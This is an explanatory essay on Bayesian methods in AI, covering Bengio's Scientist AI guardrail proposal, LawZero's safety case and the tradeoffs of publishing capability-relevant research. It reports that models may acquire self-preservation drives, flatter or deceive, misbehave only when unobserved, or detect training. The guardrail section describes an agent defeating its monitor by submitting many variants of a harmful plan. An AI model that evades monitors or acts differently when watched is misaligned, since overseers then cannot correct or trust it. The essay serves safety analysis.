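Yudkowsky has since changed his forecast. He had once mocked other people's hopes for neural networks, but by 2023 he feared that they were nearly enough to surpass human intelligence. In a TED talk that year, he described modern AI systems as giant, inscrutable arrays of numbers that engineers nudge towards better performance until they start to work. His "wild guess" was that building something smarter than humanity would take between zero and two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer.

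His defenders say that he got the timing wrong, which he has admitted, but that his real objection was always that nobody could understand neural networks well enough to trust them with great power. They have a point, since he raised the same concern in 2013 and researchers still can't fully explain what happens inside a large network. But timing mattered a great deal to an organisation choosing which research to do. If MIRI's leaders had expected gradient-trained networks to approach general intelligence within ten years, they would have had much less reason to spend several of those years looking for a replacement.

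The other defence is that Bayes' rule was never meant as a design. When Horgan asked whether the brain is Bayesian, Yudkowsky guessed that it was not literally a Bayesian engine. He compared the question to asking whether a Honda Accord runs on a Carnot engine, the ideal engine of thermodynamics. No car contains a Carnot engine, but every car obeys the laws that the ideal describes. Similarly, he argued, people can reach accurate beliefs only through a process that makes good use of evidence and suitable prior assumptions, whether or not it represents any probabilities.

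The comparison is helpful, but the Bayesian limit can't always be calculated. With the Carnot formula, engineers can calculate that an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most half of that heat into work, so they know how much room there is for improvement. Bayes' rule gives such a limit for the drawer of bent coins, but nobody can calculate one for the text of the internet. The developer of a language model mostly learns how much room there is by training a larger model.

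In 2015, MIRI made the more modest claim that probability theory is useful because it helps people see what can go wrong. For example, a system that gives a hypothesis a prior probability of zero can never learn that it is true, however the system is built. MIRI accepted that neural network researchers could have got quite far without the theory, and that nobody tries to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner. It hoped to find more tools like probability theory that would be useful however people eventually built general AI.

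If MIRI had found a theory that helped with every AI design, it would also have helped with the dangerous ones. This breadth was the best argument for doing the research, but it was also an argument for keeping the results secret. Logical induction was safe to publish largely because it fell so far short of being such a theory.

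## Scientist AI and the return of Bayesian methods as safety research

MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent with something people could understand, and made little progress. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, has proposed keeping gradient descent but changing what it trains networks to do. He co-wrote the 2015 *Nature* review that forecast the success of deep learning. He says in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier.

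*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to such agents called "Scientist AI". It would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but have no goals of its own. The design revives much of the old Bayesian programme, this time mainly for safety.

### Keeping more than one theory

The proposal is a response to AI agents, systems that plan and act to achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and some way of affecting the world. A Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have no goals, and it could only output probabilities. They suspect that current training produces goals by accident. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for answers people like may teach it to flatter or deceive.

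They also worry about overconfidence. When several theories fit the data equally well, ordinary training can settle on one and ignore the rest. Bengio's talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* illustrates the danger with a robot that faces two doors and has two equally likely theories about them. In one, going left kills people and going right leads to cake. In the other, going left leads to cake and going right does nothing. A robot that picks a theory at random and acts on it will go left half the time and kill people on half of those occasions, a 25% risk of killing people. A robot that uses both theories will calculate a 50% risk on the left and none on the right, so it will go right.

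### The world model and the inference machine

A Scientist AI has two main parts, one of which is a world model that generates theories. Each theory consists of statements in English or a formal language, with arrows from causes to effects. A theory is therefore like a Bayesian network, except that nobody has to list the variables in advance. As in Solomonoff induction, shorter theories have higher prior probabilities.

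Much of the training data would be text, and much of that text would be false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal safety case, gives the example of a Flat Earth Society claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training data would record only that the society made this claim. Whether the claim is true would be a hidden variable, with a probability that depends on everything else in the data. A user could then ask how likely the claim is to be true, rather than how likely somebody is to write it.

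The inference machine is a neural network that answers such questions. It is needed because a theory can be much simpler than its consequences. For instance, the rules of Go fit on a page, but no computer can work out perfect play. The inference machine would train on imaginary situations that the world model generates, much as TabPFN trains on artificial tables. This is amortised inference, and the network's answers would approximate the posterior predictive.

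Because the world model can produce unlimited practice material, Bengio and colleagues expect computing power, rather than data, to limit the network's accuracy. This is true only of how accurately the network matches the world model. If the world model is wrong about printers, more practice will make the network reproduce those mistakes more accurately.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

The world model can't list every theory, so it has to sample good ones. Bengio's group has worked on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, for this purpose. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to that object's reward. Here the objects are theories and the reward is the prior times the likelihood, so a trained GFlowNet samples theories in proportion to their posterior probability.

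Suppose a homeowner finds a damp patch on the bedroom ceiling, and there are four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Reward | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
| Roof: cracked tile | 5 | 50% |
| Roof: blocked gutter | 1 | 10% |
| Plumbing: leaking tank | 3 | 30% |
| Plumbing: loose joint | 1 | 10% |

The network first chooses between the roof and the plumbing, and then picks a particular fault. It should choose the roof 60% of the time, and then the cracked tile five times out of six, so that it picks the cracked tile 50% of the time overall. A program that only maximised reward would choose the cracked tile every time.

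The network doesn't know at the start that the rewards add up to 10. It keeps an estimate of the total, Z, and one common method trains it to reduce

loss = (log(Z · p(x)) − log R(x))²

where p(x) is the probability that it produces explanation x, and R(x) is the reward. Suppose Z is already 10 and the network still chooses at random, so that each explanation has a probability of 1/4. For the tile, Z · p(x) is 2.5 and the reward is 5, so a gradient step raises the tile's probability. For the gutter, the comparison is 2.5 with 1, and the probability falls. Once the loss is zero for all four explanations, every p(x) equals R(x) / Z. (If the network could reach the same explanation by several routes, the loss would need another term.)

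This target is closely related to the one in RLHF, where a penalty stops the theatre's chatbot from always giving its highest-scoring reply. The RLHF target would be the same as the GFlowNet's if the original chatbot gave all replies equal probability, β were 1, and the reward were log R.

Markov chain Monte Carlo could sample explanations too, but it can get stuck near the first good one. Bengio says in his talk that he hopes a neural network can guess where to look for others. For example, if it has found good explanations at three corners of a rectangle, it may try the fourth.

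The method can miss explanations, though. Suppose the network has learned to produce only the two roof explanations, choosing the tile 5/6 of the time and the gutter 1/6 of the time, with Z at 6. Then Z · p(x) is 5 for the tile and 1 for the gutter, which match the rewards. The loss is zero on every explanation the network produces, so training gives no sign that it is leaving out the plumbing, which should get 40% of the probability.

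In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio says the really serious danger is that the system misses a true theory. It could then fail to foresee a catastrophe, whereas taking a false theory seriously may only make it too cautious. He suggests deliberately sampling unlikely theories during training and making sure the system considers every theory in the scientific literature. These steps would help with dangers people already understand, but less with those nobody has thought of.

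### The guardrail

A Scientist AI could also check the actions of an ordinary AI agent. Suppose an agent that looks after a hospital's computers proposes restarting a server at night. There are two theories about the server:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm if the agent restarts it |
|---|---|---|
| It only handles billing | 95% | 0.1% |
| It also runs the alarms on patients' monitors | 5% | 40% |

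The overall probability of harm is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2.1%. If the hospital has set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the restart. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and let the agent go ahead. If a technician then finds that the alarms run on a different machine, the risk falls to 0.1% and the agent can restart the server.

Bengio's earlier post describes searching instead for any single plausible theory that predicts enough harm. The alarm theory alone contributes 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, so this rule would also block the restart. The rule would fail if twenty theories each contributed 0.1%, because the total would be 2% but no single theory would exceed the limit. Its advantage is that the program can stop searching as soon as it finds one such theory.

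Doing nothing can also be dangerous, so the 2026 safety case compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds from not acting. If leaving the server alone carries a 0.5% risk because it might crash during the day, restarting it multiplies the odds of harm by about 4.3. The guardrail blocks the action if the logarithm of this ratio, here 1.45, is above a chosen threshold.

"Harm" is also vague. A delayed appointment might or might not count as harm. Bengio and colleagues want the system to consider every plausible interpretation of a safety rule, which is sensible. But a guardrail that blocks anything someone could plausibly call harmful may block a lot of useful work, and users would be tempted to raise the threshold.

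The most difficult case is an agent that tries to get past the guardrail. If it can propose 1,000 versions of a harmful plan, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of approval, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets through. Operators could stop the agent after a few refusals. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, so somebody would have to keep improving it as fast as the agents improve.

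*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can correctly label every agent as safe or unsafe. The proof uses the same trick as Legg's, with an agent that runs the program on itself and does the opposite of what the program predicts. This result is a weaker objection to a guardrail, which judges one action at a time and can refuse when it is unsure. But contrived cases matter more here than they did for Legg, because an agent might try to defeat its guardrail.

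*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls around it. In the hospital, that could mean a technician who approves restarts and a backup for the alarms.

### The safety case

The 2026 safety case tries to show that the predictor used as a guardrail is itself very unlikely to become dangerous. Its main requirement is "consequence invariance", meaning that training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. If a developer released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts turned out best, a version that made the world easier to predict would have an advantage, even if it did so by manipulating people. The proposal therefore requires the developer to choose between versions using only a fixed set of data.

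Bengio and colleagues then group possible predictors by their training error and prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument therefore depends on why both numbers should be small. C should be small because nothing in the training favours dangerous predictors. R should be small because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgments, all in the same direction. If a plot needed 20 approvals, and each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all 20 would be wrong once in 10²⁰ attempts.

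But mistakes with a common cause aren't independent. A predictor that had missed the theory about the hospital alarms might approve every step of a plan involving that server. The theorem would still be true, but R could be much larger than it would be if the mistakes were independent. The safety case excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but mistakes with a common cause are hard to classify as either uncoordinated or deliberately deceptive. Estimates of C and R for a real network would make the theorem much more useful.

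The safety case also covers self-fulfilling predictions. If a trusted AI predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but if it predicts that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there and the bank survives. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the AI should give. Under the 2025 proposal, the AI would predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The later version uses Pearl's do-operator to work out the effects of publishing each forecast. An ordinary program then chooses among the forecasts that would come true if published, using rules that people have to write and can inspect.

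A further objection is that a network may have learned things that don't appear in its answers. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer suggests relevant statements, such as "this server runs the alarms", and the predictor estimates their probabilities and uses them in its answer. An explanation therefore has to help the system predict well during training. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because some of what a network has learned may be impossible to put into words.

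### Whether it needs the inference that failed to scale

In the Scientist AI proposal, the theories, the prior and the probabilities are explicit, as Pearl wanted, but neural networks trained by gradient descent do the calculations that were too hard for earlier systems. The proposal also avoids the main difficulty of Bayesian neural networks, because it needs one network that generates many theories rather than a probability distribution over a network's weights. In effect, it starts from the view that probability theory describes what a good learner approximates, and trains the network to approximate it.

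These methods may still not scale. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have so far tried them only on specialised theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models. They also admit that systems with an explicit model of the world have generally been less successful when they had to learn the model than when people supplied it, as in Go. Their guarantee that the answers become correct with enough computing power doesn't show that the methods will be fast enough to use. Markov chain Monte Carlo has a similar guarantee, and they reject it because it can be too slow.

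Some older problems remain. The prior depends on the language in which the system writes its theories, just as AIXI's depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. The posterior may also predict badly, as research on cold posteriors showed. The safety case covers only safety relative to the posterior, and leaves open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers.

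The approach also requires turning most of the world's text into statements that are definitely true or false. "Red is the best color" would have to become a record that a particular person said so. The safety case sets out requirements for this step but no finished algorithm. The full system also wouldn't start from an existing language model, because that model might already have absorbed human drives, so LawZero would have to give up a convenient source of knowledge and pay for its own training run.

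### What LawZero has done

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop Scientist AI. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero started with $30 million and over a dozen researchers. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale.

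By mid-2026 LawZero had more than 25 researchers and hoped to have about 70 by the end of the year. In July it published the safety case, and LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale. It has also published research on whether a model could use the kind of noise in its calculations to detect that it is being trained.

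So LawZero's main public result is a mathematical argument about a system it has not yet built. Its first product is likely to be more modest. The Logic's *the small team in montreal trying to save the world from ai* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail for other companies' models. The 2025 proposal would build such a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model, which is much cheaper than training a Scientist AI from scratch but gives up the strongest safety argument. Even so, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio said he was now very convinced that people could build AI systems without hidden goals.

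### The UK institute's agenda

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists similar work among the research priorities of its Alignment Project. In the Scientist AI section of *Probabilistic Methods*, AISI asks what language the prior should use and how to test GFlowNets. Nobody knows an efficient way to measure how closely a GFlowNet matches its target, because the target is too hard to sample from. The network that ignored the plumbing shows why such a measurement matters. AISI also wants tests that compare a Scientist AI's honesty with that of existing systems.

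Another part of the agenda is estimating the probability of very rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A model might also misbehave only when it is unlikely to be caught, so ordinary tests could miss it. AISI is looking for methods that estimate such probabilities without waiting for the event to happen. These methods could be useful even if nobody builds a Scientist AI, because they apply to the models companies already have.

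The agenda also covers how to combine logic with probability, including how a system should reason before it has worked out everything that follows from its beliefs. Logical induction was a theoretical answer to that question. AISI's examples are closer to current practice. One is to number the claims in a language model's reasoning and link them in a graph, so that people or programs can check each step.

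### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues discuss how their own work could be dangerous. Someone could ask a Scientist AI how to make a biological weapon, or use it to design propaganda. They could also turn it into an agent by writing a short program that prompts it for what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next prompt.

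A guardrail has to predict the consequences of actions to judge them, and an agent could use the same predictions to choose its actions. In principle the agent needs little else, since AIXI consists of only a predictor and a rule for choosing actions. A system that got better at recognizing when a plan would disable a hospital's alarms would also become more useful to someone who wanted to disable them.

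The 2025 proposal offers several defences. The predictor would keep no memory between questions, a second copy would check for dangerous questions and answers, and developers would protect the system from theft. The lack of memory is a weak defence, because the program asking the questions can keep a record. The second copy could stop ordinary customers, but someone who stole the weights could switch it off. Bengio and colleagues say that laws and treaties are needed as well as technical measures. The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

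Some of this conversion may be intentional. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place, would be a good starting point for building safer agents. They also think people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend against a dangerous one. A predictor with no goals would then be a step toward an agent, although one built more carefully than today's agents.

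A defender could reply that AI companies are already building powerful agents, so one more route to them adds little risk. This argument is reasonable if the predictor is no more capable than existing models. It is weaker if the method works as well as its inventors hope, because they expect it to need much less real-world data than language models do. Companies that build agents would want that advantage too, and they could adopt the world model and the synthetic training data without the restrictions meant to keep the system safe.

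In his talk, Bengio favours a network of frontier laboratories under democratic control, which would share their research with one another but not publish all of it. MIRI kept its results within one small organisation. Under Bengio's arrangement, more people could check the work and no laboratory would be the only one with the most powerful AI, but more people could also leak the work.

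## What the cases imply for judging capability risk

Bengio's network of laboratories would have to decide, case by case, which results to withhold from outsiders, as MIRI had to do on its own. The history of Bayesian AI gives some evidence of how well anyone can make such decisions.

The table shows how a hypothetical assessor in 2010 might have rated the capability risk of new AI methods. She is well informed and shares the common view of the time that probabilistic methods are more promising than neural networks. Her ratings are guesses, made with knowledge of what happened later. For ideas newer than 2010, the rating is what she might have said if somebody had described the idea to her.

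The third column shows whether probability proved central as the architecture of AI systems, as the standard they approximate, or as a component.

| Case | What people predicted | Reading that held | What transferred | Likely rating in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian networks | Machines would reason about an uncertain world | None, for general AI | Some engineers' experience, little of the method | High |
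| AIXI | Working programs would approach an ideal agent | Standard, for prediction | A goal for researchers, and a theory of prediction as compression | Low, because nobody could run it |
| Probabilistic programs | Machines would learn from a few examples, as people do | Component, in experimental hybrids | Test problems, and the aim of combining parts | High |
| Bayesian neural networks | Averaging over weights would improve predictions | Component, in small models | A few ideas for training and fine-tuning | Medium |
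| Networks that imitate Bayesian inference | Training on samples from a prior would give Bayesian forecasts | Standard, in small networks | TabPFN, for data in tables | Low |
| Techniques that deep learning absorbed | Better models of images and other data | Component | Variational autoencoders, diffusion, the penalty in RLHF | Low |
| MIRI's theories | A theory of ideal reasoning would help people build safe AI | None so far | Nothing known from logical induction | Low, but higher at MIRI |
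| Scientist AI | Explicit probabilities will make AI safer | Too early to tell | Nothing yet | High |

No case supports the architecture reading, although Scientist AI could still change that. The ratings are also a poor guide to what transferred. Little transferred from the designs that looked like plans for a mind, and the techniques that spread furthest looked like minor statistics. The reparameterisation trick, for instance, is a way to estimate a slope when a calculation includes a random number, and it seems unlikely that anyone in 2010 would have wanted to keep it secret.

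But a technique can spread widely without being dangerous. Diffusion greatly improved image generators and did much less for language models, which are closer to general AI. The assessor's low rating for it may have been right, even if her reason was wrong.

### Why some methods won

The best-known explanation is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs. This helps at first, but progress then slows, and a more general method overtakes these programs by using far more computation. Chess programs designed around human understanding of the game lost to deep search, and the same thing happened in Go twenty years later.

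This fits several of the cases. An engineer has to choose the variables in a printer network, and BPL's designers had to build in knowledge of pen strokes. Legg's proof that a powerful predictor must be complex also fits, because nobody could write down that much knowledge by hand.

However, a probabilistic method won in one of Sutton's own examples. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, the losing programs contained knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. The winners were hidden Markov models, which use probabilities to infer a hidden sequence, such as the sounds a speaker intended, from a recording. A hidden Markov model is a simple Bayesian network that learns its probabilities from data. So a probabilistic method can succeed under Sutton's rule if it learns enough for itself.

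AIXI is harder to fit into Sutton's account. It consists of learning and search, the two methods he recommends, and has almost no human knowledge built in. More computation always helps its computable version, AIXItl, but only a little, because each extra bit of program length doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster could consider programs only ten bits longer. A language model's error also falls slowly as computation increases, but developers have found each improvement worth paying for. The amount a method gains from each increase in computation seems to be what matters, and Sutton's essay gives no way to estimate that in advance.

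His rule also has important exceptions. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* says that almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks fails, as the rule predicts. The discussion lists some that succeeded, including attention, connections that skip layers, and better ways of representing word order, all of which became standard in transformers. An assessor who dismissed every new structure would have been right nearly every time but would have missed the transformer.

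Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, thinks the available hardware played a large part in determining which research approaches succeeded. By her account, researchers had most of the ingredients of deep learning decades before it succeeded, but ordinary processors were bad at the huge matrix multiplications it needs. Graphics processors, which companies had developed for games and film, turned out to be good at them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

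Many Bayesian methods suit graphics processors less well. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, for example, each step depends on the one before, so a program can't run a chain's steps in parallel. Hooker's explanation is therefore plausible for some of the cases, but she admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Two of the cases suggest that hardware was only part of the reason Bayesian methods did not lead to general AI. Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on chips designed for neural networks, and it still did badly on damaged photographs. In the 1990s, Bayesian networks had the hardware advantage, because ordinary processors handle complicated sequences of instructions well. Yet Bayesian networks led only to useful products then, and to nothing like a general reasoner.

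If Hooker is even partly right, a risk rating can go out of date without any new discovery about the method. In March 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues used graphics processors to train large neural networks to read handwritten digits. The assessor would probably have seen this as a paper about handwriting. Something similar could happen again, since *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips designed for transformers may be holding back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage instead of writing one token at a time. Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million, which a large AI company could easily afford if the method looked promising enough.

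The choice of tests can also favour a method. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that once a method does well on popular benchmarks, more people work on it and tune it, and its results improve further. ImageNet favoured programs that could learn from a million labelled pictures. If researchers had cared as much about Omniglot, which gives only one example of each character, probabilistic programs might have kept their lead for longer, though somebody would still have had to describe each new kind of object for them.

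Some theorists say instead that the Bayesian ideal was right and that engineers reached it by another route. The experiments with small networks partly support this view. But the ideal can't explain why neural networks won, because Bayesian networks, probabilistic programs and Bayesian neural networks were also meant to approximate it.

### Withholding by default

In 2018, MIRI began keeping most results private unless it had a reason to release them. The best argument for such a rule is that a researcher can publish a secret result later but can't take back a published one. The rule also makes sense if a few results cause nearly all the danger and nobody can tell which ones. The assessor's ratings suggest that people are bad at identifying them.

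Even research meant only to explain AI systems can help people build better ones. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, found that some parts of a transformer find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The designers of a rival architecture called Hungry Hungry Hippos tested for this kind of ability with small tasks and adjusted their design until it could do them.

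*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judges that the work in this example probably won't bring powerful AI much closer and that such an architecture is unlikely to become the state of the art. It nevertheless concludes that most good interpretability research should not be published. Drawing such a broad conclusion from a case with so little effect is reasonable only if one expects that a similar finding will occasionally matter a great deal.

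*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* says that close study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements" in models. The essay uses this to defend interpretability against critics who call the field useless, but the same improvements are a reason for caution for anyone worried about capability risk.

### Publishing by default

A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* sees no need for general caution about interpretability, and argues for withholding a result only when there is a specific reason to think it advances capabilities. The commenter compares these exceptions to research on nuclear fission. In 1940, physicists in the United States kept quiet about measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. They had good reason to, because they knew what a reactor needed and why a rival might want one.

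The assessor in 2010 had no comparable knowledge of what general AI needed. Her specific suspicions would have been about Bayesian networks and probabilistic programs, so a rule that depended on those suspicions would have held back the wrong papers.

A stronger argument for publishing is that most research has no effect on when dangerous AI arrives, while secrecy always prevents outsiders from correcting the work or building on it. Secrecy also gains very little time if somebody else is about to make the same discovery.

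### Did human feedback speed up AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a difficult case for this argument. From 2017, safety researchers did much of the early work on it at OpenAI. They wanted to get a basic method working before they tried to supervise systems whose answers people can't easily judge. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022.

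Critics say that this safety research removed an obstacle to selling language models. They give human feedback much of the credit for the success of ChatGPT, which drew money into AI and set Google and Microsoft racing each other. They also point out that few companies had tried the method seriously before ChatGPT, so competitors might not have developed it soon on their own.

Defenders answer that OpenAI could have trained a similar chatbot to imitate good conversations written by people. They think ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and built on a much better model than the public had seen. They also argue that slowing AI by leaving it badly behaved would only have led to a more sudden jump later, when somebody fixed the problem.

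In one exchange, a defender guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and a critic guessed eight to sixteen. Both estimates cover the whole product, so the effect of human feedback alone would be smaller. The two sides disagree mostly about how well the alternative to human feedback would have worked. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in early 2023, seemed to support the critics, because observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. But Microsoft may have just trained it badly. A fair comparison would need two versions of the same model, one trained each way, released to similar users.

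The effect may also have grown since. Developers now use reinforcement learning to make language models reason better, often by checking whether answers are correct instead of relying on human preferences. The earlier work gave them experience and software for this kind of training. Anyone who counted only the effect on chatbots would have missed this.

### Measuring first

Safety researchers call this kind of side effect a capability externality, and some of them want to measure it rather than argue about it. They think anyone who claims that a method makes AI safer should show that it improves safety more than a general improvement in the model would.

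In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

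For each safety benchmark, they compared the ranking of the models by safety with their ranking by capability. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in safety. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4. The Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8

or 80%. It would be 100% if the rankings were identical and −100% if one were the reverse of the other.

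The benchmarks gave very different results. Ren and colleagues arranged the scores so that higher always meant safer:

| Benchmark | What a safe model does | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
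| Human jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite known tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first three benchmarks are therefore about as closely correlated with capability as those tests are with one another. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. This practice is the "safetywashing" of the study's title.

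The results on calibration are especially relevant to Bayesian methods, which people often recommend because they represent uncertainty better. Suppose one model says it is 70% sure of every answer and gets 70% right. Another says it is 100% sure and gets 95% right. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. In this simple version, where each answer is either right or wrong, it splits into two parts:

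Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first model's Brier score is 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and the second's is 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. Lower is better, so the overconfident second model scores much better because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while the root mean square calibration error, which uses only the first term of that sum, had a correlation of 20.1%. A Bayesian method could therefore look like safety research or capability research depending on which measure its developer chose.

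Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety research is distinct from capability research. Their evidence for this is weaker than their measurements. One of the authors wrote the lists of arguments for and against each topic, and they didn't test how well researchers could predict the correlations beforehand.

An assessor also can't use the correlations to predict what a new method will do. They describe how existing models differ, but she needs to know what happens when developers adopt the method. Pearl's do-operator marks this distinction. Suppose a new training method makes models refuse more jailbreaks and also improves their mathematics. The jailbreak benchmark would still have had a low correlation with capability among earlier models. To measure the method's effect, someone has to train the same model with and without it, using the same amount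 of computation, and compare both the safety and capability scores.

Even that experiment measures only the immediate effect. The deep belief network of 2006 read digits only slightly better than its rivals, and that result didn't show how much the network would encourage other researchers. Nobody could have measured the effect of logical induction, because there was no practical program to test.

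### An example in which 5% and 10% lead to opposite decisions

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have planned on the assumption that another kind of AI won't replace gradient-trained networks soon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the abilities that large models acquire through gradient descent. Its co-authors include Shane Legg, who wrote his thesis under Hutter, and Noah Goodman, one of the creators of Church.

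Samuel Albanie, another co-author, says in an interview (Filan, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*) that the assumption is fairly loose. For instance, the plan would still apply if another architecture replaced the transformer. But he says a computationally limited Bayesian agent that chose actions by expected utility would require "pretty heavy revisiting" of some parts of the plan.

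In the same interview, Filan suggests a rough way to estimate how long the present approach will last. It treats each year as a toss of a coin from the drawer of bent coins, where heads means that the approach survives the year. If deep learning took over in 2012, it has survived 14 years. The posterior predictive probability that it survives another five is then 15/20, or 75%, so the chance that it is replaced is 25%. If one replacement in five would come from probabilistic methods, the chance that they replace deep learning within five years is 5%. This estimate ignores almost everything people know about AI, but it is a better starting point than enthusiasm for a particular method.

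Now suppose a researcher has invented a probabilistic method that makes an AI system's reasoning easier to check. She estimates the good and harm that would come from publishing it, in arbitrary units:

| | Method becomes central to general AI | Method doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 4 |
| Harm | 50 | 1 |
| Net | −40 | +3 |

If q is the probability that the method becomes central, the expected value of publishing is

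−40q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 43q

The value is zero when q is about 7%. At 5% it is +0.85, so she should publish, and at 10% it is −1.3, so she should withhold. Two researchers who agree on every number in the table, and that the method will almost certainly not become central, could still make opposite decisions.

The harm from transfer, shown in the right-hand column, matters just as much. If it were 5 units instead of 1, publishing would do more harm than good at any value of q. The assessor in 2010 would have focused on whether a method could become central, which may have been a mistake even where her probabilities were reasonable.

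Defenders of the work on human feedback say that others would soon have done it anyway. If that halved both the harm and the good from publishing in this example, the decision would still change at 7%. The argument makes the decision less important, but it favours publishing only if the harm is reduced by more than the good.

She could also share the method privately with safety researchers. Suppose this achieved half the good and caused a tenth of the harm. The net value would be 0 if the method became central and 1.9 if it didn't, so private sharing would never be worse than complete secrecy, and it would beat publication whenever q was above about 2.7%. These figures assume that few people leak the method and that the group includes the right people. Still, the example suggests that there are often more options than publishing or withholding.

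### Questions to ask about a new result

In 2026, an assessor can judge capability risk on better evidence than how much a method resembles a mind. AXIOM, a game-playing agent from 2025, is a useful test case because its probabilistic design is new and its developers published detailed results.

She could first look at how much knowledge people have to build into a system. AXIOM's designers built in assumptions about how objects move, and somebody would have to replace or extend those assumptions before it could handle text, software or most real scenes.

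AXIOM's tests were short and used only simple games, so they don't show how much it would gain from a hundred times more computation and experience. She should treat this as a gap in the evidence rather than a reason for a low rating. Scores that kept rising with more computation and experience in harder games would be much more worrying than a high score in easy ones.

Capability risk also depends on how easily developers could add the method to their existing systems. AXIOM updates its model without gradients, so a company couldn't simply insert it into a language model and train the two together. But the company could run AXIOM as a separate program, much as DeepMind used Bayesian optimisation alongside AlphaGo. A poor fit with existing hardware may be temporary, so this assessment needs repeating every few years.

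To judge transfer, she should consider each part of AXIOM separately. Its search for information is unlikely to transfer, since the agent usually scored higher without it. Its way of merging categories, which lets it generalise from a few events, seems more useful. She could ask engineers who build gradient-trained systems whether they would want that part, because they know what their systems lack. They might not need it, as the best language models already learn unfamiliar games quickly.

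A result can also matter by persuading people, as deep belief networks and Legg's thesis did. AXIOM could encourage investors to fund larger systems of the same kind. This may be the most likely way for it to have a big effect, but it is also the hardest to estimate from the paper.

Finally, she should ask how much time secrecy would gain. Friston's theory had been public for years, and several groups were working on it, so keeping this one paper secret would probably have gained very little time.

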